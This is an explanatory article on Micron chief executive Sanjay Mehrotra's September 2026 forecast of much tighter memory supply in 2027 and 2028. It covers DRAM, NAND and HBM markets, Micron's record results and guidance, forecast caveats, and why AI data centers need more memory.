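# Sanjay Mehrotra's forecast of tighter memory supply in 2027 and 2028

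## Memory chips, their makers and the shortage of 2026

Micron Technology, of Boise, Idaho, makes memory chips, the parts of a computer that hold its data. On 30 September 2026 its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, forecast "much tighter" supplies of memory and storage in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, as Swain reported in *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says* (2026). Tightness is the gap between how much memory buyers want at current prices and how much makers can deliver. By the time of his forecast, buyers had been short of memory for about a year and prices had risen severalfold.

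### DRAM, NAND and HBM

DRAM and NAND flash chips make up nearly all of the memory business. DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is a computer's fast working memory. Each of its cells stores one bit, a 1 or a 0, as a tiny electric charge. The charge leaks away in a fraction of a second, so the chip must keep rewriting it, and the contents vanish when the power goes off. NAND flash is slower and costs less per bit. It traps its charge behind insulation, so it keeps data without power. Most NAND goes into phones and solid-state drives (SSDs), which combine flash chips with a controller.

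High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, consists of thin DRAM chips stacked beside an AI processor and linked by vertical connections through the silicon. Makers build it this way to increase bandwidth, the amount of data that can move each second, because an AI processor can do arithmetic faster than ordinary memory can supply the numbers. Each stack of Micron's HBM4, the generation now going into new AI systems, has twelve chips and holds 36 gigabytes. All other DRAM is called conventional DRAM.

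In a data center, servers use conventional DRAM on plug-in modules to supply data to their main processors. AI processors use HBM, and SSDs store files, databases and trained models. A PC uses DRAM for running programs and an SSD for storage. Game consoles use graphics DRAM (GDDR), which is designed for fast image processing, and flash to store games. These types of memory share many manufacturing steps, and makers can move capacity between them. A console maker therefore competes with cloud companies for factory time, even though they seldom buy the same parts.

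Production starts in a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. Micron uses discs 300 millimetres across and generally runs its fabs around the clock. Machines build up the circuits layer by layer in a cleanroom, because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. The maker then cuts the wafer into chips, packages them and tests them, partly by running them hot to expose weak ones. Some always fail, and the share that works is the yield. Output is a short multiplication:

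bits for sale = wafers × chips per wafer × yield × bits per chip

Making more wafers generally requires more cleanroom space, the dust-free floor where the chipmaking tools stand, and eventually new buildings. Finer circuits put more bits on each wafer without a new building, and better process control raises the yield. The product mix also affects how many bits a wafer produces. Manish Bhatia, who runs Micron's operations, told a conference in May 2026 that HBM takes more than three times the wafer capacity per bit of conventional DRAM, as Otto reported in *Micron* (2026). A wafer switched from server modules to HBM therefore produces less than a third as many bits. The industry measures volume in bit shipments, the amount of memory sold counted in bits.

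### The makers, and Mehrotra

Three companies dominate DRAM. In the third quarter of 2026, South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix took 37.8% and 28.7% of worldwide revenue and Micron took 20.6%, according to figures from the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). A Chinese company, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), came fourth with 9%, up from 5% a year earlier, according to an estimate from another research firm, Counterpoint, in 박's *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (2026).

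These are shares of revenue, so they move with prices as well as output. SK Hynix's share fell from 33% in the third quarter of 2025 to 25% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*. Conventional DRAM prices rose sharply over those months, but HBM made up more of SK Hynix's sales than of its two rivals', which limited the rise in its average price, as TrendForce explained in Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). SK Hynix recovered about half of the lost share a quarter later by raising prices sharply for cloud customers. Micron's share also slipped in a year when its sales nearly quintupled, so a falling share need not mean that a company is struggling.

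NAND has more large suppliers than DRAM. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron all make it, as do Kioxia of Japan, Sandisk of the United States and Yangtze Memory of China. NAND accounts for about a quarter of Micron's revenue.

Mehrotra, an electrical engineer with two degrees from Berkeley, has spent most of his career in flash memory. He co-founded SanDisk in 1988 and was its chief executive from 2011 until its sale in 2016. He joined Micron as president and chief executive in May 2017 and has also chaired its board since January 2025. His job includes both forecasting the memory market and selling memory.

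### Prices, margins and Micron's calendar

Large buyers of memory, such as PC makers and cloud companies, negotiate a contract price with the makers and revise it periodically. Smaller buyers, and any that run short, buy on the spot market, where the price changes daily. Spot prices react faster, but contract prices cover far more of the memory sold. The figures below are contract prices or makers' averages. In the past, few buyers fixed a price for long. Micron said in its *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report to US regulators, that customers were "generally reluctant to enter into long-term, fixed-price purchase contracts" because the industry was so volatile.

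Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the goods. Micron's was 87.0% in the quarter that ended on 3 September 2026, up from 45.7% a year earlier, according to the Chinese financial news service 财联社, in *美光第四财季业绩、下季指引均超预期，盘后股价小幅震荡* (2026). Quarterly revenue rose from $11.3 billion to $54.2 billion, while the direct cost of the goods rose from roughly $6.1 billion to $7.1 billion. A memory chip costs about the same to make whatever it sells for, so a rise or fall in its price changes profit by nearly the same amount.

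Micron's fiscal year ends on the Thursday closest to 31 August, so fiscal 2027 began in early September 2026, and its first quarter covers September to November. Mehrotra's forecast was for the calendar years 2027 and 2028. A Micron figure for "2027" can therefore refer to either the fiscal year or the calendar year, which starts four months later.

An extra week also distorts some of the growth rates. Micron's fiscal 2026 had 53 weeks instead of the usual 52, and the extra week fell in the final quarter, since Micron (2026) had closed the previous quarter on 28 May. In that fourteen-week quarter, Micron's DRAM revenue rose 27%, with average prices up by a percentage in the high teens and bit shipments up by a mid-single-digit percentage, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). At a constant weekly rate, the extra week alone would have raised shipments by nearly 8%. Micron therefore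 probably shipped no more DRAM per week over the summer than in the spring, and the underlying growth in DRAM revenue came from price.

### Why memory moves in cycles

DRAM is close to a commodity. Chips of the same type from Samsung and Micron are largely interchangeable, so buyers choose mainly on price and availability, and a small surplus or shortfall can change the price sharply.

Demand for memory chips can change in months, but supply takes years to catch up. Micron has raised its spending plans for fiscal 2027 mainly to bring new cleanroom space into use from late 2028, about two years after the decision, and a new fab then needs several more quarters to reach volume. When demand jumps, makers can produce little more than their existing cleanrooms allow, so buyers bid up prices until some of them give up, and makers' profits soar. High prices give every maker the same reason to build,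 so they tend to order new plants at about the same time.

The plants then also open at about the same time, whether or not buyers still want that much memory. Makers have spent most of the money by then, and a finished fab costs nearly as much to leave idle as to run, so its owner keeps it running and lowers the price until the output sells. Prices can fall below cost. Makers stop investing, demand slowly catches up with the surplus, and the conditions for another shortage return.

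Micron lists this risk in the same annual report, warning that its selling prices could fall if worldwide supply increased without a matching rise in demand. Its DRAM revenue rose from $11.0 billion in fiscal 2023, during the last slump, to $28.6 billion in fiscal 2025 and more than $100 billion in fiscal 2026. Morningstar's *Micron Technology Inc MU*, an analysts' profile of the company, calls both DRAM and NAND "highly cyclical", with downturns that reduce shipments, prices and profits together.

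Large buyers are signing long-term supply agreements and relying less on the spot market, which could make the market less volatile, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026). No downturn has yet tested those agreements.

### From late 2025 to September 2026

The present shortage took hold in the last quarter of 2025. That November, TrendForce (2025) reported that makers had almost run out of stock and forecast that contract prices for conventional DRAM would rise 45–50% that quarter. The average prices makers received, including for HBM, rose somewhat less. Samsung's rose about 40%, the most of the big three, according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*.

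As AI firms moved from training models to running them for customers, cloud companies then widened their orders to include ordinary servers as well as AI servers, and with them memory modules of many sizes, as TrendForce explained in DRAMeXchange's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026). They accepted higher prices to secure supply, and other buyers had to match them or lose their allocation. For the first quarter of 2026, TrendForce expected conventional DRAM contract prices to rise another 90–95%. A 40% rise one quarter and a 90% rise the next would leave a price at 2.7 times its starting level.

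TrendForce's revenue figures show how the boom developed. The totals for the earlier quarters in this table are calculated from the companies' revenues and market shares.

| Quarter | Worldwide DRAM revenue | Change on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | about $41 billion | |
| October–December 2025 | about $54 billion | +29% |
| January–March 2026 | about $97 billion | +81% |
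| April–June 2026 | about $155 billion | +60% |
| July–September 2026 | $193 billion | +25% |

Counterpoint's own count was almost the same. It put DRAM revenue at nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 369% from a year earlier, as TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reported. Bit shipments rose only about 4% from the previous quarter, according to 钛媒体's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026). Even if shipments had grown by 25% over the year, the average price per bit would have had to rise to nearly four times its earlier level to account for the revenue.

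Counterpoint put that average at $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter. A gigabyte is eight gigabits, so 16 gigabytes, a common amount in a laptop, would cost about $243 at that price. This is only a rough guide, since the average includes expensive HBM and a laptop maker may well pay a different price.

NAND revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was up around 400% from a year earlier, while bit shipments were up 14%, according to Choi (2026) in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*. The average price per bit was therefore well over four times what it had been a year earlier.

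By September prices were still rising, but more slowly. Swain noted that cloud companies and server makers had economised since the first half of the year by switching some machines from 96- and 128-gigabyte memory modules to 32- and 64-gigabyte ones. In June the research firm IDC had forecast that the average PC would sell for 17% more in 2026. On 30 September, the day of Micron's earnings call, TrendForce forecast that contract prices would rise again in the fourth quarter, by 10–15% for conventional DRAM and 15–20% for NAND.

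## What Mehrotra said on the call of 30 September 2026

Mehrotra made his forecast on Wednesday 30 September 2026, during Micron's quarterly earnings call. On such calls, executives discuss the latest results and take questions from analysts who follow the company's shares, while the public can listen by webcast. Micron released its results at 4:02 p.m. New York time, just after the US stock markets closed, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Micron Q4 2026 Earnings* (2026). Micron (2026) had scheduled the call for 4:30 p.m. New York time, or 2:30 p.m. in Boise. Most of the coverage followed on 1 and 2 October, so some accounts carry those dates.

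Mehrotra and the chief financial officer, Mark Murphy, began with prepared remarks, which Micron also posted on its website, and then answered analysts' questions. The prepared remarks included the forecast of tighter supply, the statement that Micron could not see when the shortage would end, and comments on prices. Later in the call, Mehrotra told analysts how much of the 2027 output Micron had committed. Executives can choose the words of a script in advance, so its exact phrasing matters more than that of an answer given on the spot.

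### "Much tighter" in 2027 and 2028

Mehrotra said he expected supply and demand conditions in memory and storage to be "much tighter in calendar 2027 and 2028 than they were in 2026", Swain reported. His forecast covered both DRAM and NAND across the whole industry.

A market can tighten while output grows if demand grows faster. Suppose makers produce 100 units of memory one year and buyers want 110. If makers produce 125 the next year and buyers want 145, the shortfall doubles from 10 units to 20, even though output rose 25%. Micron forecast that the industry's NAND bit shipments would rise by a percentage in the low twenties in 2026 and in the mid-twenties in 2027 and 2028, according to an AI-assisted Chinese translation of the call that the financial news site 华尔街见闻 published in *美光电话会* (2026). At 25% a year, the industry would ship 56% more NAND in 2028 than in 2026. Micron still expected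 NAND to be in short supply in 2027 and 2028.

In the remarks that reporters quoted, Mehrotra did not estimate the gap between supply and demand. It would be hard to measure, because makers report what they ship but nobody publishes how much memory buyers wanted but did not get. Mehrotra counted customers' continuing requests for more supply as part of the strong demand. Those requests may overstate demand, since a buyer who expects to receive only part of an order has a reason to ask for more than it needs.

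He also compared 2027 and 2028 only with 2026. The forecast would therefore be right even if supply was less tight in 2028 than in 2027, as long as it was much tighter in both years than in 2026.

Mehrotra also made a weaker claim. Slashdot's *Micron Projects Tightening RAM Shortages Through 2028 As It Generates Record Profit* (2026) quotes him as saying, "In calendar 2027 as well as 2028, we see demand exceeding supply." He then added that Micron saw "greater tightness in the industry". The weaker claim would still hold if the shortage eased a little but continued through 2028, though he would be wrong that the market had tightened.

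Some reports got the years wrong. Ehsan (2026), in *Micron Blew Past Estimates and Says It Can't See When the Memory*, quoted Mehrotra as saying "fiscal 2027 and 2028", and the Chinese translation has fiscal years in one passage and calendar years in another. Swain's quotation from the prepared text has calendar years. Mehrotra used calendar years again when he repeated the forecast in November, as reported in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Micron CEO says memory supply gets even tighter in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Micron's fiscal 2027 and 2028 include the last four months of 2026, which Mehrotra used as part of his baseline, and leave out the last four months of 2028.

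The confusion is understandable, because Mehrotra made a separate prediction the same day about Micron's own performance. In a statement issued with the results, he said Micron expected "an even stronger fiscal 2027", as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Micron CEO bets fiscal 2027 tops a record 2026, raises capital spending* (2026). The company could have a record fiscal 2027 even if the shortage began to ease before the end of calendar 2027.

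### No "line of sight" to balance

Mehrotra said that even counting the new cleanroom space the industry plans, Micron did not have "line of sight to when supply and demand will return to balance". Swain noted that earlier industry forecasts had put that return in 2028.

This statement describes what Micron can foresee. Mehrotra gave no end date, and he did not say that the shortage would last beyond 2028 or become permanent. A company may be unable to see the end of a shortage simply because it lacks good information about demand three years ahead. Ehsan's description of it as "a shortage with no visible end" is fair if it means that Micron cannot see an end, not that there won't be one.

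Mehrotra did not define "balance" either. Supply and demand can meet without any extra output if the price rises until some buyers drop out and the rest can buy all they want. He presumably meant a market in which customers could get the memory they had planned for without bidding against one another. Without a definition, people looking at the same market in 2028 could disagree about whether balance had returned.

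### Output committed for 2027

"More than 75% of our output is already committed for 2027," Mehrotra told analysts. He said most of Micron's talks with customers were now about 2028. Much of the committed supply is covered by strategic customer agreements (SCAs), Micron's name for its multi-year contracts with binding volumes. Micron has signed 26, all on take-or-pay terms, which means the customer pays for the agreed volume even if it does not take delivery.

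The figure describes business already done, so it is firmer than the other claims about 2027. In the quoted remark, Mehrotra did not say whether he was counting bits, wafers or dollars, whether he meant the fiscal or the calendar year, or how much of the total was in SCAs rather than looser arrangements. Only part of the committed output may therefore be under take-or-pay terms.

The figure also covers only Micron, which took about a fifth of worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Three-quarters of its DRAM output would therefore be only about 15% of the market by value. Heavy advance orders show that Micron's customers expect to need the memory or fear going without it, but not how much Samsung, SK Hynix and the Chinese makers will have available to sell. For 2028, Mehrotra described negotiations, which customers can still abandon.

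Three months before calendar 2027 began, less than a quarter of Micron's output for that year was still available, and buyers without an agreement would have to compete for it.

### Customers paying more

Mehrotra was most specific about prices when he discussed HBM. In the prepared remarks, he said that Micron had signed agreements for most of its calendar 2027 supply at prices well above the previous year's. Ehsan quoted him as saying, less formally, that much of the volume had "already sold out for 2027" and that "the prices are much higher than 2026".

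*마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'* (박, 2026) also reported that the price rise would narrow the profitability gap between HBM and conventional DRAM. HBM is the more advanced product, but conventional DRAM had become more profitable as its price soared during 2026. Part of the increase in HBM prices is therefore catching up with the earlier rise in conventional DRAM prices.

Mehrotra also said that any new SCA negotiations involving new pricing were at higher prices, based on current market conditions and the outlook. He did not give a percentage for either increase in the quoted remarks. He compared HBM prices in 2027 with those in 2026, which leaves open how prices will move during 2027. The comparison also does not apply to all memory, since laptop DRAM or SSD prices can move differently from HBM prices. His comments on "much higher prices" later drew criticism.

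### The results and the guidance

Micron announced the forecast alongside the best results in its history. Revenue for the fiscal fourth quarter was $54.2 billion, up 379% from a year earlier, and gross margin was 87.0%. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Micron almost quadruples its revenue thanks to AI's insatiable demand for memory* that net income rose to $37.7 billion from $3.2 billion. Operating profit, which subtracts costs that gross margin leaves out, such as research and administration, was 80.7% of revenue, up from 32.3% a year earlier, according to 박.

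In fiscal 2026, revenue was $133.2 billion, up from $37.4 billion the year before, and net income was $85.0 billion, up from $8.5 billion. About 41% of the year's revenue came in the final quarter.

Micron's two data-center units accounted for 63% of the quarter's revenue, but buyers outside the data center were paying shortage prices too. The unit that sells to phone and PC makers had a gross margin of 90%, the same as the core data-center unit, while the cloud memory unit had 83%, according to 财联社. Murphy said on the call that NAND prices had risen about 30% from the previous quarter and that Micron's "inventory levels and supply remain extremely tight", as Swain reported.

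Analysts had expected revenue of $51.0–51.5 billion, depending on who compiled the estimates. In June Micron had forecast $50.0 billion, plus or minus $1.0 billion, with a gross margin of about 86%. Actual revenue was 8% above the midpoint of that range, so Micron's guidance was too cautious for a single quarter in which prices were rising. This is weak support for a forecast that runs to the end of 2028, because a memory maker knows far more about the next three months, for which it already has many of the orders, than about later years.

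Micron forecast revenue of about $61.5 billion, give or take $1.5 billion, for the first quarter of fiscal 2027, which runs from September to early December. It also forecast a gross margin of about 86.25%, adjusted to leave out certain costs, such as pay in the form of shares. The revenue forecast was 13% above the summer quarter that had just ended, which had itself grown 31% from the quarter before. Most of the slowdown in growth comes from the extra week in the summer quarter.

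| Fiscal quarter | Weeks | Revenue | Revenue per week | Adjusted gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026 | 13 | $41.5 billion | $3.2 billion | 84.9% |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 14 | $54.2 billion | $3.9 billion | 87.0% |
| First quarter of 2027 (guidance) | 13 | $61.5 billion | $4.7 billion | 86.25% |

Micron's revenue per week rose by about 21% in the fourth quarter, and its guidance implies another 22% rise in the first. The company therefore expected weekly revenue to keep growing at about the same pace.

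The margin guidance was slightly below both the 87.0% Micron had just achieved and the 86.7% analysts expected. Murphy said the first quarter should be the low point for gross margin in fiscal 2027. Because the cost of making a memory chip changes slowly, Murphy was in effect predicting that Micron's average prices will hold up until at least the end of August 2027.

One widely shared headline mixed Micron's guidance for the next quarter with its results. *Micron projects tightening RAM shortages through 2028 as it generates record profit* (Morales, 2026) gave a record gross margin of 86.25% and a quarterly profit of more than $53 billion. Those figures match the guidance, since 86.25% of $61.5 billion in revenue is $53.0 billion. The $53 billion is also gross profit, before research, administration and tax. Gross profit for the quarter Micron was reporting was about $47.2 billion.

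### The share price

Micron's shares closed unchanged at $1,065.11 before the announcement. In after-hours trading they rose about 2%, then slipped below the closing price, according to 财联社. They had jumped more than 13% in June, after the previous quarter's results.

By then the shares had gained 273% since the start of the year. Wheatley attributed the calm to investors having expected excellent results. The reaction is poor evidence of what investors thought of the supply forecast, because it came within an hour or so of record revenue, strong sales guidance and a slightly disappointing margin forecast. They may have believed Mehrotra and already priced in a long shortage, or they may have doubted him but let the stronger sales guidance offset their doubt.

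### The legal status of the forecast, and Micron's interest in it

Before Mehrotra spoke, Satya Kumar, who runs investor relations at Micron, warned listeners that the call would include forward-looking statements, meaning the company's predictions, plans and expectations. He said that these statements rested on current assumptions and that Micron had no obligation to update them, and he referred listeners to the company's regulatory filings for the risks. Companies routinely give such warnings. Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026), from March, opens with much the same one.

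The warning has a legal purpose. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors in the United States generally cannot win damages over a wrong forecast if the company labelled it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could change the outcome. If the warnings were inadequate, investors must still prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. The law protects honest mistakes so that companies will share their expectations. Micron therefore faces little legal risk if memory is plentiful in 2028.

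That protection does not cover statements of present fact. Mehrotra said that Micron had committed more than 75% of its 2027 output and had signed HBM agreements at higher prices. Auditors and regulators could check both claims, and an executive who knowingly misstated such facts could face a fraud suit. Both claims therefore deserve more trust than his prediction of a tighter market, however well he understands the industry.

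Micron also gains if people believe the prediction. Most of its talks with customers were about 2028, the second year of the forecast shortage. Buyers who expect memory to be scarcer that year will be more willing to sign early, accept a higher price and commit to a fixed volume. Investors who expect a long shortage will pay more for the shares. Mehrotra would have had these incentives whether or not the forecast was sound, so they don't prove that he exaggerated, but they are a reason to look for other evidence.

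Micron planned about $25 billion of capital spending in the first half of fiscal 2027 and more in the second half, with most of the increase going into new buildings. If demand falls short, the company will be left with expensive space it does not need, so the spending suggests that Micron expects high demand at the end of the decade. It is weaker evidence that Micron expects supply to be much tighter in 2027 than in 2026, because much of the new space will not open until late 2028 or later.

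## Why Micron expects data centers to need more memory

Micron's forecast rests mainly on data centers, which already account for most of its sales. In the summer quarter, its core data-center unit took in $18.0 billion, 11.4 times as much as a year earlier, and its cloud memory unit took in $16.3 billion, 3.6 times as much, 박 reported. The combined $34.3 billion was about a third more than data-center revenue in the spring quarter, which Micron gave as just over $25 billion on its June earnings call. Because the summer quarter was a week longer, average weekly revenue grew by less, about a quarter.

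Higher prices explain much of the growth. Over the year, Micron's data-center sales rose about 5.6-fold, while its sales to everyone else, mainly makers of phones, PCs and cars, rose about 3.8-fold. The average price of DRAM rose nearly as much as sales to this second group, so those customers probably received little more memory than before. If prices rose equally for both groups, the volume sold to data centers grew by nearly half relative to the volume sold to everyone else. This is a rough estimate, since HBM prices rose less than most. Consistent with this shift, Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* reports that the unit serving PCs and phones was the only one to ship less memory that quarter.

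### How a language model uses memory

A large language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that its developer sets during training. The computer running the model has to keep all of them in memory. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which would nearly fill four of Micron's 36-gigabyte HBM4 stacks.

The model also needs memory for each conversation. It produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. Working through the whole conversation again for every token would waste a great deal of computing, so the system stores the intermediate results. For each earlier token it keeps a key, which determines how strongly that token affects the next one, and a value, which carries the token's information forward. This store is the key-value cache. Its size in bytes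 is:

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per value × tokens

The 2 is there because the system stores both keys and values. The layers are the successive stages of calculation in the model, each with its own keys and values. Within a layer, several heads make separate comparisons between tokens, and the head dimension is how many numbers each key contains. In a model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and two bytes per number, each token adds 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes. The cache therefore grows in proportion to the length of the conversation.

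| Tokens in the conversation | Rough length in English words | Key-value cache |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 megabytes |
| 8,192 | 6,000 | 2.7 gigabytes |
| 131,072 | 100,000 | 43 gigabytes |
| 1,048,576 | 800,000 | 344 gigabytes |

At 131,072 tokens, the length of a long book, one user's cache would not fit in an HBM4 stack. Users can share one copy of the weights, but each generally needs a separate cache. An AI processor with eight stacks would have 288 gigabytes of memory. After loading the 140 gigabytes of weights, it would have room for three conversations of that length, or about 34 conversations a tenth as long. Operators spread large models over many processors, but the same calculation applies to the whole group.

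According to 华尔街见闻's translation of the September call, Mehrotra gave three reasons why AI work needs more memory: models have more weights, handle longer contexts, and serve more users at once. More weights take up more space, while longer contexts and more users both increase the cache. These last two effects multiply, so twice as many users with conversations twice as long need four times as much cache.

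The memory's speed matters as well as its capacity. To produce each token, the processor has to read the weights and the user's cache, which total 183 gigabytes for the longest conversation in this example. (Some models use only part of their weights for each token, which reduces the amount read but not the amount stored.) If the memory delivers 10 terabytes a second, each read takes 18 milliseconds and the user gets at most about 55 tokens a second. At half a terabyte a second, roughly what a well-equipped server gets from ordinary modules, the limit would be fewer than three tokens a second. AI processors therefore need HBM even though other DRAM can hold the same data.

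### HBM on AI processors

Micron expects demand for HBM to grow faster than demand for conventional DRAM through 2028, 华尔街见闻 reported. HBM revenue also grew faster than total revenue in the summer quarter, though Micron does not give the amount.

Demand for HBM depends on how many AI processors customers buy and how much HBM each one carries, and both have been increasing. If processor sales rise by 30% and the HBM on each processor by 20%, demand rises by 56%. In March 2026, Micron began shipping HBM4 for Vera Rubin, the new AI system from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI processors. Micron's HBM4 output was growing about twice as fast as its output of the previous generation had, according to S&P Global (2026). Micron is also working with Nvidia on a custom version of the next generation, HBM4E, for later processors.

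A processor's designers fix the amount of HBM well before the product goes on sale, and buyers cannot add or remove stacks. A cloud company that finds HBM too expensive must buy fewer processors or choose a different design. This makes HBM demand easier to predict than demand for server modules. Customers also commit early. Micron had allocated all its HBM for calendar 2026 by the last quarter of 2025, and by September 2026 it had agreements for most of its 2027 supply. Its forecast for 2028 still depends on processors that customers have not yet ordered.

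Faster growth in HBM would tighten the market for all DRAM, because each bit of HBM uses more than three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of conventional DRAM. The size of the effect is unclear from the forecast, because HBM could outgrow conventional DRAM even if both grew slowly.

### Conventional DRAM in AI and ordinary servers

An AI processor works alongside ordinary processors, which prepare its data, manage users' requests and run other programs. Their conventional DRAM can also hold parts of the key-value cache that the AI processor does not need immediately, leaving room in its HBM for active conversations.

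AI also creates work for servers without AI processors. When an AI agent searches a database or tests a program it has written, it usually does so on an ordinary server. Cutress (2026), in *Q&A with Micron's VP and GM of Memory*, interviewed Praveen Vaidyanathan, who manages Micron's cloud memory products, about why demand jumped in late 2025. According to a Chinese translation of the interview, Vaidyanathan said customers had invested heavily in AI processors but too little in supporting computing equipment, and then suddenly needed both. This agrees with TrendForce's report that cloud companies extended their orders to ordinary servers that winter. Part of the jump may therefore have been delayed purchases, which need not recur every year.

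Micron expects worldwide server shipments to grow by a high-teens percentage in both 2026 and 2027. It also expects the memory in each server to grow a little more slowly than it had previously forecast, because supplies are tight. For example, an 18% rise in shipments would increase total demand for server memory by 18% if memory per server stayed flat, and by about 30% if it grew by 10%.

For comparison, Micron expected the whole industry's DRAM bit shipments to grow by a percentage in the mid-twenties in 2026. Server demand would outpace growth of 25% only if memory per server rose by at least 6%. The forecast of a tighter DRAM market therefore depends on more memory in each server, more HBM, or both, in addition to growth in the number of servers.

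### Solid-state drives

Micron's revenue from data-center SSDs was close to $10 billion in the summer quarter, more than ten times what it was a year earlier and over two-thirds of its NAND revenue. Micron said in June that the spring figure was just over $5 billion, more than double the winter figure. NAND prices rose about 30% between spring and summer, so Micron must also have shipped considerably more.

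The yearly comparison gives a similar result. Average NAND prices across the industry rose a little over fourfold over the year. If Micron's data-center drives rose in price about as much, the company shipped more than twice as many bits in them as a year earlier, while the industry's total NAND shipments grew only 14%.

The first of Micron's two reasons for expecting further growth is the key-value cache. When a user stops typing, the operator can delete the cache and rebuild it later, which takes computing time, or move it to cheaper storage. Reading a 43-gigabyte cache back from an SSD at 14 gigabytes a second takes about three seconds. That is too slow for producing tokens, but it can be quicker and cheaper than recalculating a book's worth of text. Storing caches on SSDs therefore creates a new use for NAND without replacing HBM.

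The other reason is that Micron expects data centers to replace hard disks, which store data on spinning magnetic plates, with SSDs. SSDs are faster and use less space, but disks have long cost less per bit. NAND flash has become four times as expensive, which gives data centers less reason to replace their disks and weakens this part of Micron's case. The price rise matters less for cache storage, because a disk would often be too slow for it.

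### The August estimate of unmet demand

In August 2026, Mehrotra said that data centers wanted about 50% more memory than Micron could ship. The company could therefore meet about two-thirds of their demand.

If the estimate is right, Micron could increase its data-center shipments by half before running out of buyers, so demand could fall well short of expectations without causing a surplus. But the remark was only about Micron. Customers that cannot get enough from Micron may buy the rest from Samsung or SK Hynix, so other suppliers may be meeting part of the demand that Micron cannot. The amount customers want also depends on price, and some who want 50% more at today's price would want less if they had to outbid others for it.

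### Cars and robots

Mehrotra also expected demand from outside the data center, from what Micron calls "physical AI". He said that cars able to drive themselves on at least some roads, without a person ready to take over, typically need more than 200 gigabytes of memory and several terabytes of storage. That is more than ten times as much as today's partly automated cars have. He expected humanoid robots to need similar amounts. He expected physical AI to become an important source of demand only by the end of the decade, although TechRadar's *Fed up of AI eating all the RAM?* (2026) put the robots in its headline.

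Physical AI could matter to the fabs Micron is building for 2030, but it can do little to tighten the market in 2027 or 2028. Counterpoint's figures for revenue and average price imply that makers shipped about 13 billion gigabytes of DRAM in the third quarter of 2026, or about 52 billion a year at that rate. A million cars with 200 gigabytes each would use 0.2 billion gigabytes, less than 0.5% of a year's output. It would take about 13 million such cars a year to use 5%. At Counterpoint's average price, the DRAM would also add about $3,000 to the cost of each car.

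### Orders placed twice

A cloud company that needs 100 units and expects makers to deliver only two-thirds of any order may ask for 150. If the maker delivers 100, it counts the other 50 as unmet demand, although the customer has everything it needs. Such inflated requests could in principle produce the entire 50% gap that Mehrotra described in August. A company can also send the same request to all three large makers, each of which then counts it as demand.

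This is a familiar danger in the chip business. As soon as supply improves, buyers stop inflating their orders and use up the stock they have built, so demand falls just as output rises.

Micron's best protection against exaggerated orders is the take-or-pay contract, which Fortune (2026) described after the June call, since buyers must pay for what they order. Customers can still exaggerate their requests for additional supply, because they pay nothing until they sign a contract. Even a signed contract does not show how quickly the buyer will use the memory, since a customer that fears a worse shortage later may pay for stock it does not yet need. The HBM agreements are therefore better evidence of real demand than the August estimate, especially as buyers need a matching processor for each stack.

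### Smaller modules and smaller caches

TrendForce reported in July 2026 that buyers were switching to smaller server memory modules, which lets them use less memory per server. A server with sixteen 128-gigabyte modules has 2,048 gigabytes of memory, and switching to 64-gigabyte modules halves that. Cloud companies can still install the servers, so the number of servers may keep growing while demand for memory slows.

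Micron has partly accepted this point by lowering its expectation for memory per server. It attributed the change to tight supply, which implies that customers would buy larger modules if they could. That is plausible for programs that run better with more memory. If so, cheaper memory would bring back some demand and limit any fall in prices. But some operators may find that the smaller modules work well enough and never return to the larger ones.

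Software can save memory too. Storing each number in the cache in one byte instead of two cuts the example from 43 gigabytes to 21, usually with some loss of precision. Designers can also use fewer key-value heads. The example already includes this saving, since it assumes 8 heads and would need 344 gigabytes with 64. Other methods discard tokens that have little effect on the answer, or let several users share the cache for identical opening text.

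These savings may not reduce total demand. If each cache shrinks by half but the total length of all conversations doubles, operators need as much memory for caches as before. Vaidyanathan argued that better models and cheaper tokens had both increased the use of AI. Cutress compared this to the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption by making it cheaper to use. Vaidyanathan agreed but said nobody could predict the effect while new models appeared every three months.

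Micron therefore has a reasonable explanation of how memory demand could hold up as compression improves, but no estimate of how much usage will grow. The effect of compression may also differ by product. A smaller cache does not reduce the HBM built into each processor, so it lowers HBM demand only if operators buy fewer processors. Operators can cut back on server modules and SSDs much sooner.

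### A slowdown in AI spending

The largest risk to the forecast is that cloud companies and AI developers spend less. Memory takes up a growing share of their budgets. Data centers spent roughly $120 billion on DRAM in the third quarter of 2026, up from about $22 billion a year earlier, assuming they accounted for about the same share of other makers' DRAM sales as of Micron's total sales. Most of the increase came from higher prices. Unless budgets keep rising, each price increase leaves less money for processors, buildings and power, and a company that buys fewer processors also needs less memory.

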